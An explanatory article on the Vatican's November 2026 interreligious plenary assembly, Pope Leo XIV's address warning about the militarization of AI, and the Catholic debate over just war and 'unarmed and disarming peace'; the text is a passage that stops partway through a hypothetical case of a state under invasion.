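# The Vatican's November 2026 interreligious assembly on peace, artificial intelligence and war

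## What is the Dicastery for Interreligious Dialogue, and what is a plenary assembly for?

The Dicastery for Interreligious Dialogue is the Vatican department responsible for the Catholic Church's relations with other religions. A plenary assembly is a meeting to which it calls all its members. It held its 15th in Rome from 24 to 26 November 2026, on how interreligious dialogue can help educate people for an "unarmed and disarming peace". This is Pope Leo XIV's phrase for a peace that does not rest on weapons or threats and leads opponents to lower theirs. The pope received the participants on the last day. In his address, *Partecipanti alla Plenaria del Dicastero per il Dialogo Interreligioso*, Leo XIV (2026) warned that the militarization of AI (the growing use of artificial intelligence in weapons, targeting and military decisions) hands more and more decisions about life and death to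 machines.

In Vatican usage, interreligious dialogue means organised exchange and cooperation between followers of different religions. Talks among Christian churches count as ecumenism, which a separate office handles.

### The Roman Curia and its departments

The Roman Curia is the central administration of the Catholic Church. It serves the pope roughly as ministries serve a head of government, but each office acts in the pope's name and only with authority he has given it. A dicastery is one of the Curia's departments. *Praedicate Evangelium* (Francis, 2022), the law that now governs the Curia, provided for sixteen dicasteries, which are legally equal and cover fields from doctrine and the appointment of bishops to charity and communication. A prefect governs each one, with a secretary as deputy.

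The department for other religions began during the Second Vatican Council, the meeting of the world's Catholic bishops that ran from 1962 to 1965. Pope Paul VI announced a "Secretariat for non-Christians" in his homily on Pentecost Sunday 1964. He formally founded it on 19 May, as its then president told Vatican News in *The Dicastery for Interreligious Dialogue* (2021). The bishops had not yet agreed on the teaching about other religions that the office exists to carry out.

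Hotchkin's encyclopedia article *Secretariat for Nonchristians* lists the office's early work as a bulletin three times a year, guidelines for dialogue with particular religious groups, and a short account of the Catholic faith for readers outside it. In 1974 a commission for relations with Muslims joined the Secretariat. John Paul II reorganised the Curia on 28 June 1988 and renamed the office the Pontifical Council for Interreligious Dialogue, so its name no longer referred to other believers as non-Christians. It became a dicastery on 5 June 2022, the day *Praedicate Evangelium* took effect.

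Francis set out its tasks in articles 147 to 152. The dicastery promotes and supervises relations with "members and groups of non-Christian religions", organises studies and conferences, and helps local bishops train people for dialogue. It also sends greetings for the feasts of other religions. In 2026 these included messages to Buddhists for Vesak in May and to Hindus for Deepavali in October. Article 148 lists peace first among the goods that the dicastery's relations with other believers should promote. These articles do not mention AI, but article 21 requires every office of the Curia to study the major problems of the age.

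Like every curial office, the dicastery cannot make laws or issue general decrees with the force of law, and it must submit decisions of major importance to the pope for approval. The Secretariat of State, which runs papal diplomacy, must clear in advance any document that touches on relations with states, which would presumably include an appeal to governments for a weapons treaty. The dicastery must also consult the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith on questions of doctrine. It can therefore study issues, convene meetings, advise and publish, and it has some standing to speak for the Church to other religious communities, but it has no say over what any army buys or does.

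### *Nostra aetate*, and why Judaism belongs elsewhere

The teaching behind all this is *Nostra aetate*, the declaration on non-Christian religions that the Council issued on 28 October 1965. In its five short sections, the bishops said that the Church "rejects nothing of what is true and holy" in other religions, and they asked Catholics to respect those religions' ways of life and doctrines. They wrote with appreciation of Hinduism and Buddhism and with esteem of Muslims, and they rejected the old charge that the Jewish people as a whole were guilty of Jesus's death. *Roman Catholic Church*, the Columban missionaries' guide to Church documents, describes the declaration as the first time the Church spoke positively about other religions. The declaration does not treat all religions as equal, because it also commits the Church to go on proclaiming Christ as "the way, the truth, and the life".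 Catholics have argued ever since about how the two commitments fit together.

The declaration was originally meant only to heal relations between the Church and the Jewish people. *A Journey of Hope* (Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, 2026), a note issued jointly with the dicasteries for Christian unity and for interreligious dialogue, traces the text to the aftermath of the Shoah. Pope John XXIII asked Cardinal Augustin Bea to draft it after meeting the Jewish scholar Jules Isaac. The draft was expanded to include other religions only during the Council's sessions.

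That history helps explain why the dicastery deals with every non-Christian religion except Judaism. Relations with Jews belong to the Dicastery for Promoting Christian Unity, which has a special commission for them. Francis gave no reason for the split in *Praedicate Evangelium*. It is partly inherited, since Bea headed the Vatican's Christian unity office when he took on the draft. It is also partly theological, since the Church does not regard Judaism as simply another religion outside itself. *Nostra aetate* recalls in its fourth section that Jesus, the apostles and most of the first disciples came from the Jewish people, and the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith calls this the first official Church teaching to recognise Christianity's Jewish roots clearly.

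So the Vatican can hold a meeting on religion, war and peace without the office that handles Catholic-Jewish relations running any part of it. That is a real gap in the dicastery's reach, because much of the current argument about religion and war concerns the Middle East. The Curia's rules do, however, provide for joint work when a matter involves more than one office.

### Who attends a plenary, and how often it meets

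A dicastery's members are its governing board. The pope appoints cardinals in Rome and abroad, and some bishops who know the dicastery's field, to five-year terms. Depending on the dicastery, he can also appoint priests, deacons, members of religious orders and lay people. Members lose their seats at eighty.

Consultors are advisers whom the pope appoints for their expertise, also for five years. They study a question and give an opinion, usually in writing. *Leo appoints 12 consultors to human development dicastery, one from LA* (Adibuah, 2026) describes the twelve Leo XIV named in August 2026 as a mix of theologians, experts and professors, two of them from the University of Notre Dame.

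Most business never reaches a full meeting. The prefect and senior staff settle routine matters among themselves, and ordinary sessions require calling only the members who live in Rome. The prefect must call every member to a plenary, and this dicastery also invites its consultors, though the law does not require it. Article 26 of *Praedicate Evangelium* reserves for the plenary "matters and questions of greater importance", along with matters of general principle that the prefect wants to bring there.

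Despite its subject, the plenary is an internal Catholic meeting. *El Dicasterio para el Diálogo Interreligioso celebra del 24 al 26 de noviembre su Plenaria* (InfoVaticana, 2026) previews the November session and lists the members, the consultors and one guest from the World Council of Churches, which is also a Christian body. The rules allow outside experts, and Hotchkin records that the old Secretariat tried to bring experts from other traditions directly into its meetings.

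Article 26 also calls for a plenary every two years, so the 2026 assembly came late. The previous one met from 6 to 8 June 2022, on the theme "Interreligious Dialogue and Conviviality", according to the Holy See Press Office's *Plenary Session (6-8 June 2022)* (2022). The announcement appeared the day before the new law took effect and used both of the office's names in one sentence, with the Pontifical Council reporting that the Dicastery would meet. That session must have been the 14th, because Leo XIV called the 2026 assembly the 15th, and the 2026 programme included a review of the dicastery's last four years of work, which makes another plenary in between unlikely.

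The interval was almost four and a half years. The rule requires a plenary every two years unless the dicastery's own internal regulations, which the pope approves, set a longer period. Catholic Culture, in *Vatican dicastery meets to discuss interreligious dialogue and peace*, quoted the two-year requirement on the day the assembly opened but replaced the exception with an ellipsis. The interval was allowed if this dicastery's regulations set a long enough period; otherwise, the dicastery missed the session due in 2024.

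Turnover probably accounts for some of the delay. Cardinal Miguel Ángel Ayuso Guixot, who presided in 2022, died in November 2024. Pope Francis died the following April, and the heads and members of curial offices then lost their posts under article 18. But a session in June 2024 would have come before either death. Long gaps were also normal before the rule existed. America (2017) dated the preceding plenary, on women's role in teaching universal fraternity, to 7–9 June 2017, five years before the one on conviviality.

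The Dicastery for Interreligious Dialogue's *Post Plenary Report 2022* (2023) is the best guide to what such a meeting produces. The dicastery sent this short document of reflections and suggestions to senior churchmen with a letter of 30 December 2022, more than six months after the session. Participants wanted better-researched textbooks on religions, master's courses that believers of different faiths would attend together, and local translations of the *Document on Human Fraternity*, the 2019 declaration that Francis signed with Ahmed el-Tayeb, the Grand Imam of Al-Azhar in Cairo. They cited an annual retreat for young Sikhs and Catholics as a model. They also worried that young people rely on search engines and often lack the skills to judge what they find there about other religions.

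The report contains no decisions, deadlines or budget, and it assigns no one to carry out its proposals. It does not mention AI. A plenary isn't meant to settle Vatican policy on a question like autonomous weapons. Any influence it has comes through the bishops, schools and universities that choose to take up its ideas.

### The prefect and the secretary

Cardinal George Jacob Koovakad has led the dicastery since Francis appointed him in January 2025. He was born in 1973 in Kerala, in southern India, and trained as a Vatican diplomat. Before this post he spent several years organising Francis's foreign journeys. In the introduction to *Cardinal Koovakad on Interreligious Dialogue in a Changing World*, an interview with the cardinal, Fernandes (2026) writes that the interreligious encounters Koovakad witnessed on those trips shaped his conviction that dialogue is essential.

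In his answers, Koovakad said the dicastery recognises four forms of dialogue: ordinary neighbourly life, joint action for people's welfare, the sharing of prayer and spiritual experience, and exchange between specialists. He insisted that none of them involves merging beliefs or giving up one's own. Before the dicastery put AI on a plenary's agenda, he had already warned against judging other religions by stereotypes taken from AI or online commentary. He gave that warning at an interreligious congress in Kazakhstan in September 2025, his first major engagement as prefect (Catholic World Report, *Cardinal Koovakad defends Catholic dialogue with other religions as global tensions rise*, 2025).

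The secretary, Monsignor Indunil Kodithuwakku, is a Sri Lankan priest who provides the main continuity between the two assemblies. He already held the post in June 2022, when he presented the office's recent activities to the plenary, and the 2026 programme assigned him the same task. The secretary can vote in every session of the dicastery.

### How much weight a Vatican text carries

The magisterium is the Catholic Church's teaching authority and the body of teaching it has issued. Not all of that teaching binds Catholics equally. *Lumen gentium*, the Second Vatican Council's 1964 constitution on the Church, tells Catholics to judge a pope's intention by the kind of document he chooses, how often he repeats a teaching and how he words it. The debate over AI and peace draws on four kinds of text, and it is easy to quote them as if they all carried the same authority.

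An encyclical, the weightiest of the four, is a formal letter in which a pope sets out teaching for the whole Church and, in modern times, often for everyone else too. Popes write few of them; Francis published four in twelve years. Examples include John XXIII's *Pacem in terris* (1963), on peace, and Leo XIV's *Magnifica humanitas* (May 2026).

Popes have issued a World Day of Peace message for 1 January every year since Paul VI began the custom in 1968. The message is shorter than an encyclical, covers one theme, and is addressed to governments as much as to believers. It is the pope's own teaching, but popes do not normally use it to develop doctrine.

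A note from a dicastery, an office of the Curia, explains or applies existing teaching and cannot create law. It gains authority if the pope expressly approves it, so the wording of any approval matters when quoting the text as the pope's view. *A Journey of Hope* is such a note. Three dicasteries signed it, which shows broad agreement within the Curia but does not make it an encyclical.

A papal address is a speech to a particular audience, and much of its weight comes from what it repeats. Leo XIV's address to the plenary cites two documents of the Council, encyclicals by John XXIII, John Paul II and himself, and his own World Day of Peace message for 2026. He gave the peace message as the source for his sentence about machines and decisions over life and death.

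## What happened at the November 2026 assembly?

Vatican News published the dicastery's announcement on Monday 23 November 2026, the day before the assembly opened. *Dicastero per il Dialogo Interreligioso dal 24 al 26 novembre la plenaria* (2026), a copy of the text on the Italian aggregator Zazoom, gives the full theme, which in English is "The Contribution of Interreligious Dialogue to Educating for Unarmed and Disarming Peace". InfoVaticana noted in *El Dicasterio para el Diálogo Interreligioso celebra del 24 al 26* (2026) that the dicastery had already used the phrase "unarmed and disarming peace" in its Vesak message to Buddhists in May.

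Cardinal Koovakad presided over the assembly, which ran from Tuesday to Thursday. Catholic Culture's count of three days includes Thursday, when Leo XIV received the participants at the end of their work. The published outline has no timetable, so it is unclear how much of Thursday went to discussion.

The audience took place in the Consistory Hall of the Apostolic Palace. Reporter Ishmael Adibuah describes it as private in *Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a story from the Catholic broadcaster EWTN published in Catholic World Report. It was closed to the public, but the Vatican released the speech and photographs the same day.

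On the same Thursday, the pope also received the plenary of the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, the office that deals with poverty, migration and justice. He spoke to that group in the Clementine Hall, and the Vatican published the speech separately as Leo XIV (2026), *Partecipanti alla Plenaria del Dicastero per il Servizio dello Sviluppo Umano Integrale*. A news item about the pope addressing "a Vatican plenary" on 26 November could refer to either meeting.

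### Who took part

Angeliki Ziaka of the World Council of Churches was the only guest to join the members and consultors. Catholic Culture's report *Pope Leo* links to the list of members on the dicastery's website. The list names most of the people who were entitled to attend, but it doesn't show who did.

Pope Leo XIV's greeting gives a small clue about who attended. He addressed "Eminences, Beatitudes, Excellencies", then priests, then brothers and sisters in Christ. "Beatitude" is the title of patriarchs and some other heads of Eastern churches, so at least one was probably present. The last phrase is consistent with a meeting that had no Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist guests.

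### The World Council of Churches

The World Council of Churches is a fellowship of Protestant, Orthodox and other churches based in Geneva. The Catholic Church works with it but is not a member. Ziaka runs the council's programme on interreligious dialogue and cooperation, which is roughly the counterpart of the dicastery.

The two bodies have worked together on relations with other religions since 1977. In February 2026, three people from the dicastery, including its under-secretary, Father Paulin Batairwa Kubuya, met Ziaka and her colleagues at the Council's Bossey Institute to review that work and prepare for its fiftieth anniversary in 2027. The Council's general secretary, Jerry Pillay, received the delegation (World Council of Churches, 2026). Kuzipa Nalwamba, who directs the Council's work on unity, mission and formation, stressed the place of interreligious dialogue in Christian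 witness to reconciliation. The November plenary took up nearly the same subject.

They also organised a conference together in Rome on 23 and 24 June 2026. According to the Dicastery for Interreligious Dialogue's communiqué, *Buddhists, Christians, Hindus, Jains and Sikhs in Europe* (2026), religious leaders and scholars from all five traditions met at the Angelicum, a pontifical university. Koovakad spoke there about violence and war, and told participants that religious leaders had a responsibility to work together, especially for the sake of the young. The World Council of Churches' *What does fraternity mean to you?* (2026) includes his remarks and those of Stefano Davide Bettera, president of the European Buddhist Union.

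So Ziaka's invitation probably reflects a long working relationship more than any special interest in AI or weapons.

### The secretary's report

The outline gives no details of Monsignor Kodithuwakku's report on the dicastery's past four years, but the dicastery's announcements show some of what he had to cover from the final year.

The Rome conference in June was followed by the first Christian–Confucian Colloquium, scheduled for 4 and 5 August at Sogang University in Seoul. The Dicastery for Interreligious Dialogue announced it in a press release of 1 August, *Christian–Confucian Dialogue for Building an Ideal Society* (2026). Its partners were the Korean bishops, the university and the Korean Confucian Academy. The theme paired the Christian hope of a new heaven and a new earth with *datong*, the Confucian ideal of a society in great harmony.

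Both events were for prominent leaders and scholars, but at the end of the plenary the pope told the participants that dialogue cannot be left to specialists. Evidence from parishes and schools, rather than a list of conferences, would show whether the dicastery is reaching anyone else, though local bishops are responsible for most of the dialogue there.

### The five strands

The dicastery divided the theme into five "perspectives":

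1. The geopolitical setting, with political and ethical approaches to peace.
2. The theological foundations of peace and dialogue.
3. Artificial intelligence and human relationships, with the opportunities and challenges for human dignity in the digital age.
4. Education and reconciliation, including what education can do to heal memories and encourage dialogue.
5. Prayer, spirituality and witness, with Assisi as a model of peace.

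Neither Zazoom nor InfoVaticana names a speaker for any of these subjects, and there is no record of what the speakers argued.

If the assembly discussed the ethics of war, it most likely did so in the geopolitical strand, because that strand's title combines ethics and politics. It is unknown whether anyone there raised just war, nuclear deterrence or a treaty on autonomous weapons. The political use of religion had no strand of its own, although the pope's speech named it as one of the obstacles to peace. It could have come up in the geopolitical strand or the one on theology.

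The AI strand is the easiest to misread. Its title refers to relationships between people and allows for both benefits and dangers, but doesn't mention weapons. Participants may have discussed military AI, but they could equally have discussed chatbots, loneliness, or false claims about other religions. The warning about machines and decisions over life and death comes from the pope's speech, and nothing in the programme suggests that he took it from the participants.

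"Healing of memories", in the strand on education, is a church term for work with communities that hold grievances from past violence. People listen to each other's accounts of what happened so that they can live together without passing the hostility on. Online hatred could fit under this heading or under AI, but the outline does not assign it to either.

The strand on Assisi had the most preparation. On 27 October 1986, John Paul II invited leaders of many religions to Assisi, the Italian town of Saint Francis, to pray for peace. Forty years later to the day, an international meeting titled "Unarmed and Disarming Peace" took place there, and Pope Leo XIV sent a video message (Leo XIV, 2026, *Video Message of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to the Participants*). "We must rebuild peace everywhere, not prepare for more wars," he told them (O'Connell, 2026, *Pope Leo to interfaith peace meeting*).

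Earlier in October, Koovakad said at the Antonianum, the Franciscan university in Rome, that the 1986 Assisi gathering "enters into the ordinary teaching of the Magisterium". On 30 October his dicastery invited Christians and Hindus to pray for peace in the "spirit of Assisi". InfoVaticana mentioned both in its preview of the plenary. When the dicastery called Assisi a model, it was taking a position that it had already defended publicly that autumn and that some Catholics reject.

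After the talks, participants exchanged views in groups arranged by continent. This was a sensible division, since a bishop in Thailand lives among Buddhists and one in Senegal among Muslims. But it also means the discussions probably went in different directions, and any common conclusion would have needed a further step to bring them together, which the programme does not mention.

### The pope's address

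Leo XIV began by calling the theme timely, because conflict, distrust and division are straining the human family. He based dialogue on God's wish that everyone be saved, and described it as part of the Church's mission to bring others to Christ. He then described a world of armed conflicts, weakening trust in cooperation among nations and the manipulation of religion for political ends. Many people want peace but feel powerless, he said, and he repeated an appeal from *Magnifica humanitas* to meet, talk and negotiate. He also warned about the militarization of AI. In response he proposed "integral disarmament", which changes hearts and minds as well as reducing weapons, and he wanted religions to guard against making weapons even of thoughts and words. He described education as the forming of consciences, and mentioned young people and the fear and prejudice that spread online. InfoVaticana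 reported in *León XIV pide al Dicasterio para el Diálogo Interreligioso un diálogo* (2026) that he closed by asking for dialogue in families, parishes, schools and workplaces, and for each local Church to patiently sow trust in its own setting.

The dicastery's programme put geopolitics first and theology second, but the pope started with theology and treated everything else as following from it. His warning about AI in war is a single sentence in the fourth paragraph of his text.

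Leo XIV spoke when the work was ending, so his sentence on AI came too late to shape the session on AI. At the previous plenary, Pope Francis spoke on the first of the three days, Monday 6 June 2022, in a speech the Vatican published as Francis (2022), *Discorso del Santo Padre Francesco ai partecipanti alla plenaria*. He asked participants to think of people of other religions as people with a history, sufferings and dreams rather than in the abstract, according to Catholic Focus' *Dicastery for Interreligious Dialogue to convene from 6-8 June*. Participants could take up that request in the sessions that followed.

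### What the press led with

Journalists reported this short speech quite differently. Lusa, the Portuguese news agency, put AI first. In its headline for Observador's *Papa alerta para militarização da IA e defende diálogo inter-religioso* (2026), the pope warns about the militarization of AI and defends dialogue as a way to build peace. The summary under the headline doesn't mention AI and focuses on mission and the need to transform people's souls.

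Adibuah's story for EWTN led with the disarming of "hearts and nations" and opened by presenting dialogue as essential to ending the arms race. It mentioned AI later, as one example of the militarization of technology. A Brazilian newspaper, Gazeta do Povo, ran a Portuguese story by the same reporter under a much more alarming headline. *Papa Leão XIV alerta* (Adibuah, 2026) says that even thoughts "are being" turned into weapons. The pope had made the weaker claim that there was a growing temptation to do this.

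Two Catholic outlets led with evangelization. Catholic Culture took its headline from the passage on dialogue as part of the Church's mission and quoted the sentence on AI in full further down. InfoVaticana reported that the pope asked for a dialogue that does not dilute the Gospel. This somewhat reverses his point, because he said in the speech that dialogue, correctly understood, does not compromise the Gospel. That reassures people who are suspicious of dialogue at least as much as it cautions those who practise it.

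All these leads have some basis in the text, and each outlet probably chose largely with its readers in mind. A general newspaper has an obvious reason to prefer killing machines to missionary theology, whereas Catholics are still arguing about whether dialogue weakens mission. Judging by the order of the speech, evangelization has the better claim to the headline. But none of the five headlines mentions education, which was the assembly's theme and the subject the pope ended on.

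### What is not public

The available record consists of the outline programme, the pope's speech, some photographs and the news stories based on them. There appear to be no published papers, no minutes of the continental groups, and no resolutions or closing statement on the ethics of war, online hatred or the political use of religion. InfoVaticana relied on the speech released by the Holy See Press Office for its report on the final day, and described no decision by the participants.

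The pope condemned military AI and endorsed integral disarmament in front of the assembly's participants, who may well agree with him. But there is no public evidence that they debated or voted on either point, so it would be wrong to attribute these positions to the assembly.

More information may come out later. If the dicastery takes as long as it did with its 2022 report, a report on this assembly would appear in about June 2027.

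## What is an "unarmed and disarming peace", and does it rule out all war?

Leo XIV has not ruled out all war. He accepts that a country under attack may defend itself, but he has also called just war theory, the Church's traditional account of when fighting is permissible, "outdated". Catholics have argued since May 2026 about how to reconcile these positions. Leo first used the phrase "unarmed and disarming peace" a year before that argument began, when speaking about the risen Jesus rather than any army.

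### Where the phrase comes from

Pope Leo XIV used the phrase on 8 May 2025, the evening of his election, in a speech from the balcony of St Peter's Basilica (Leo XIV, 2025, *First “Urbi et Orbi” Blessing of the Holy Father Leo XIV*). He greeted the crowd with "Peace be with you all", Jesus's words to his disciples after the resurrection. He described this peace as "unarmed and disarming, humble and persevering", but attached no policy to it.

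Leo XIV set out the policy of an "unarmed and disarming" peace in *Peace be with you all* (2025), his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, which he signed on 8 December 2025. The message has a section on each adjective and applies the phrase to military budgets, nuclear weapons and, in one passage, AI.

By May 2026 the Dicastery for Interreligious Dialogue was using the phrase with people who don't believe in the resurrection. Its prefect and secretary sent Buddhists a letter, *Buddhists and Christians for an “Unarmed and Disarming” Peace* (Koovakad and Kodithuwakku Kankanamalage, 2026), for Vesak, the feast of the Buddha's birth, enlightenment and death. They derived this peace from truth, compassion and mutual trust, and did not name the risen Christ as its source. They set the Buddha's saying that hatred never ends through hatred beside Jesus's command to love one's enemies,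 and concluded that both traditions point to a peace that "disarms hearts before it disarms hands". This makes the phrase much easier to share across religions. But the letter doesn't discuss self-defence or deterrence, and its advice about governments is that believers should urge them towards dialogue.

### The two adjectives

The shortest official definition is in the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Theme of the Message for World Day of Peace 2026*. It describes an unarmed peace as one "not based on fear, threats or weapons" and a disarming peace as one that can resolve conflicts, open hearts and generate trust.

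"Threats" is the most important word in the first half because it covers deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening the attacker with more harm than the attack is worth. Two rivals whose missiles have kept them from fighting for fifty years are at peace in the ordinary sense, but their peace is not unarmed.

Leo XIV starts from the arrest of Jesus, who told Peter to put his sword away. He calls Jesus's life an unarmed struggle in real political circumstances and admits that Christians have often been complicit in violence since. He writes that governments' thinking now goes far beyond legitimate defence, to the point where people may consider it a fault to be unprepared for war. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures he cites, world military spending rose 9.4% in 2024 to $2,718 billion, or 2.5% of global output. He also complains that schools,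 universities and the media increasingly teach people to see threats and to think of security only in terms of arms.

In both English and Italian, "disarming" can mean taking away someone's weapons or winning them over. Leo uses both senses. He writes that "goodness is disarming" and offers the Christmas story as the model, since Christians believe God came as a child who could not defend himself. A person who faces no threat has less reason to be defensive. In relations between states, Leo takes the idea to mean diplomacy, mediation and international law. He also repeats Augustine's advice to love the enemies of peace, which meant listening to them and not cutting off relations.

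The Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference to present the Message for the World Day of Peace* (2025) includes two testimonies that bear on whether goodness can disarm people. Pero Miličević, a priest in Mostar, was seven when soldiers attacked his Bosnian village in July 1993 and killed 39 people, including his father. He then spent seven months in a prison camp with his mother and siblings. He said he found peace only through forgiveness and by going back to the camp as an adult. Maria Agnese Moro is the daughter of Aldo Moro, the Italian statesman whom the Red Brigades murdered in 1978. For about fifteen years she has met former members of Italy's armed groups, with mediators present, and she has found that hearing their pain made it impossible to go on hating them.

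These cases deserve to be taken seriously, but both are about reconciliation after the killing had stopped. A government with a hostile army on its border wants to know whether unarmed people can halt an attack, and neither case shows anyone doing that.

### Integral disarmament

Leo's account of why armies and attitudes belong together comes from John XXIII, who published the encyclical *Pacem in terris* on 11 April 1963, about six months after the Cuban missile crisis. The key paragraph on integral disarmament, number 113, is short, and its reasoning depends on the paragraphs around it. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

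1. Governments arm because they are afraid. In *Pacem in terris* (John XXIII, 1963), the pope accepts that they don't intend aggression and sees no reason to disbelieve them.
2. When one country adds to its weapons, its rivals feel they must do the same. Students of international relations call this the security dilemma: each side's precautions look like preparations for attack to the other.
3. The best this can produce is a balance of arms, under which people live in constant fear. Even if nobody dares to start a war deliberately, an accident could start one.
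4. A treaty can cut the weapons and leave the fear. Each government then still has a motive to cheat, or to build whatever the treaty doesn't cover. John did not put it in these terms, but his conclusion seems to need it.
5. So disarmament must "reach people's very souls", and mutual trust must replace equal stocks of weapons as the basis of peace.

None of this means a country should give up its weapons while its neighbour keeps them. In the paragraph just before, John asked all sides to reduce their arms simultaneously, with effective inspections. A few paragraphs later, he also asked governments to negotiate treaties sincerely and keep them faithfully.

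The English translation, in which John calls arms reduction "impossible" without a change of mind, is too strong. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, though they trusted each other so little that each posted inspectors at the other's missile plant. They used verification in place of much of the trust that John thought necessary. A defender could answer that Mikhail Gorbachev's change of mind came first, and that the treaty collapsed in 2019 after Washington concluded that Moscow was cheating. Arms cuts therefore seem possible between enemies, but they probably won't last if the enmity does. The Italian text, which has "impossible or nearly so", is closer to this.

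Pope Francis revived the idea in 2023 for the encyclical's sixtieth anniversary. He knew it would sound utopian to some but called it "healthy realism", according to Catholic News Service's *On 60th anniversary of 'Pacem in Terris,' pope calls for disarmament*.

### When Catholic teaching has allowed war

Just war theory grew out of the writings of Augustine in the fifth century and Thomas Aquinas in the thirteenth. Its current official form is in the Catechism of the Catholic Church, the summary of doctrine that John Paul II issued in 1992. Paragraph 2309, which the National Catholic Register's *Can Wars Still Be Just?* quotes in part, sets four conditions for armed defence, and a government must meet all of them at once:

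- The damage that the aggressor inflicts is "lasting, grave, and certain".
- All other ways of ending it have proved impractical or ineffective.
- There are serious prospects of success.
- Fighting will not produce evils worse than the one it is meant to remove. The Catechism adds that the power of modern weapons weighs very heavily here.

Nearby paragraphs forbid attacks on civilians. Those responsible for the common good decide whether a case meets the conditions, which in practice means the government considering war decides. This is the theory's obvious weakness, and most of recent popes' criticism of the theory concerns it.

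The permission to fight was already provisional, since in *Gaudium et spes* (1965) the Second Vatican Council allowed governments a right of defence only for as long as no international authority was strong enough to protect them. Popes before and after the Council made war harder to justify. John XXIII wrote that in the atomic age war is no longer a sensible way to restore violated rights. Andrea Tornielli, the Vatican's editorial director, takes this to mean that the just war doctrine "was finished" (Tornielli (2023), in *A timely but neglected encyclical*), which probably reads too much into it. John rejected one of the classic reasons for going to war, recovering what another state has wrongly taken, but repelling an attack is a different reason, and the Council expressly kept it two years later.

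John Paul II condemned the planned invasion of Iraq in January 2003. That May, Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, the future Benedict XVI, questioned whether a "just war" was still possible, given that modern weapons strike far beyond the combatants. Pearls and Irritations' *The Catholic Church removes ‘just’ from the theory of war* traces a line from Ratzinger through Francis to Leo. In paragraph 258 of *Fratelli tutti* (2020), Francis wrote that it is now "very difficult" to invoke the old criteria, but stopped short of calling it impossible. He added in a footnote that the Church no longer upholds Augustine's concept of just war. When asked in 2014 about the Islamic State's attacks on minorities in Iraq, Francis had said that it is licit to stop an unjust aggressor, though he stressed that he was not saying "bomb" or "make war".

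### What Leo XIV has said about the wars of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Leo objected from the start. On Palm Sunday he preached that no one can use Jesus to justify war. President Donald Trump responded angrily to Leo's criticism of the war, according to Anabaptist World's *Pope Leo calls just war theory ‘outdated’ in new encyclical*. In April Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, used just war theory to defend the war. That month Leo told reporters that he could not be in favour of war (Winfield 2026, *Pope Leo says he carries a photo of a slain Muslim boy*) and urged both governments to resume talks.

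Leo's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica humanitas*, followed on 25 May. In paragraph 192, he wrote that just war theory, which people have too often used to justify any kind of war, "is now outdated". He added that this was "without prejudice to the right to self-defense in the strictest sense". Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago told Reuters that Leo was concerned about leaders who use the theory to justify going to war (The Express Tribune, 2026).

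Twelve days later, a journalist on the papal plane asked Leo about Vance's argument. Leo replied, "There is no just war there," meaning Iran (Giangrave (2026), in WNYC's *Pope Leo says war with Iran is not a 'just war'*). It's an odd answer from someone who has just retired the theory, since he seems to be applying it. The same article reports that he said on the flight that he was worried for Ukraine.

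The moral theologian Tobias Winright doesn't think Leo is a pacifist, and thinks he has kept more of just war doctrine than it appears. Winright (2026), in *Did Pope Leo actually reject just war theory?*, points out that the Catechism treats the strict conditions for legitimate defence and the traditional elements of just war doctrine as the same list, so a pope who keeps those conditions also keeps most of the doctrine. Winright also finds several of the criteria in the encyclical itself, where Leo wants force to be a last resort, proportionate to the aggression, and never aimed at civilians.

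Others see a bigger change. Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican's development office, told EWTN that the right to self-defence stands but that it is "impossible to justify a war". In *With Pope Leo leading, peace teaching is eclipsing just war tradition*, Cardinal McElroy, the archbishop of Washington, welcomes progress towards putting peace-building and nonviolence at the centre of Catholic teaching.

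Some Catholics object to the word "outdated". Word on Fire's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Just War Theory* (2026) finds it ironic that an Augustinian friar should step away from a theory that Augustine began. Winright makes a better objection, borrowed from the Jesuit John Courtney Murray, that people constantly break the Ten Commandments but nobody concludes that they are outdated. By the same reasoning, if governments abuse the just war criteria, the remedy is to apply them more strictly.

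Leo put the question to the world's cardinals at a formal meeting, called a consistory, on 26 and 27 June. He told them in his opening homily that war is "never blessed by God", as Catholic News Service's *Cardinals describe candid discussions on war, synodality at Pope Leo's consistory* reported. Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, the head of the Vatican's doctrinal office, argued for a much narrower idea of legitimate defence that excludes pre-emptive and disproportionate war. He gave Gaza and southern Lebanon as examples, according to the National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV Closes Consistory With Appeal* (2026). Many discussion groups wanted to speak of "proportionate" self-defence instead of just war. The meeting was closed, so this account rests largely on the Vatican's summaries.

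Fernández gave a reason to doubt that the new wording would help. The Sunday Examiner's *End of June consistory* (2026) reports that he criticised Russia and the United States for invoking self-defence to justify their part in conflicts in the Middle East. Governments therefore abuse "self-defence" as readily as "just war", and changing the label won't stop them. A clear rule against striking first could help. Kurian's *From aggression to response to aggression* (2026) quotes a canon lawyer who similarly said that people now use the old theory to justify aggression, though it was meant to justify responding to it.

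Leo closed the consistory by saying the subject needed further work, with "theological and pastoral rigor". In late August he praised military service, and The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo defends military service as a ‘noble mission’* related his remarks to the dispute over just war. Kurian had left open in July whether the Catechism would change. On 5 November, less than three weeks before the plenary, *Is the Catholic Church’s just-war theory obsolete?* (Mathis, 2026) still described a rethink in progress.

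The most plausible reading is that Leo has kept the conditions for a just war but dropped the term. On this reading, a defensive war can be permissible, but nobody should call it just or blessed, and starting a war is not permissible. It is less clear whether a state may go to war to defend other people. John Paul II taught in 2000 that states may have a duty to use force against an aggressor who is overwhelming a civilian population, which "self-defense in the strictest sense" may or may not include.

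### A state under invasion

Suppose a large country sends its army into a smaller neighbour to annex a border province.

The first condition is the easiest. Troops are inside the country and intend to stay, so the damage is grave, lasting and certain. A month earlier, when the same troops were massed across the border, the damage was not yet certain. The smaller country could still have called up reserves and dug in, but a first strike would have failed this condition.

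The next condition is last resort. The government doesn't have to let the invader advance while diplomats try every possible channel, because talks that only give the attacker time are not an effective means of ending the harm. The condition still applies after fighting begins, so if the invader makes a serious offer to withdraw, the government has to take it up.

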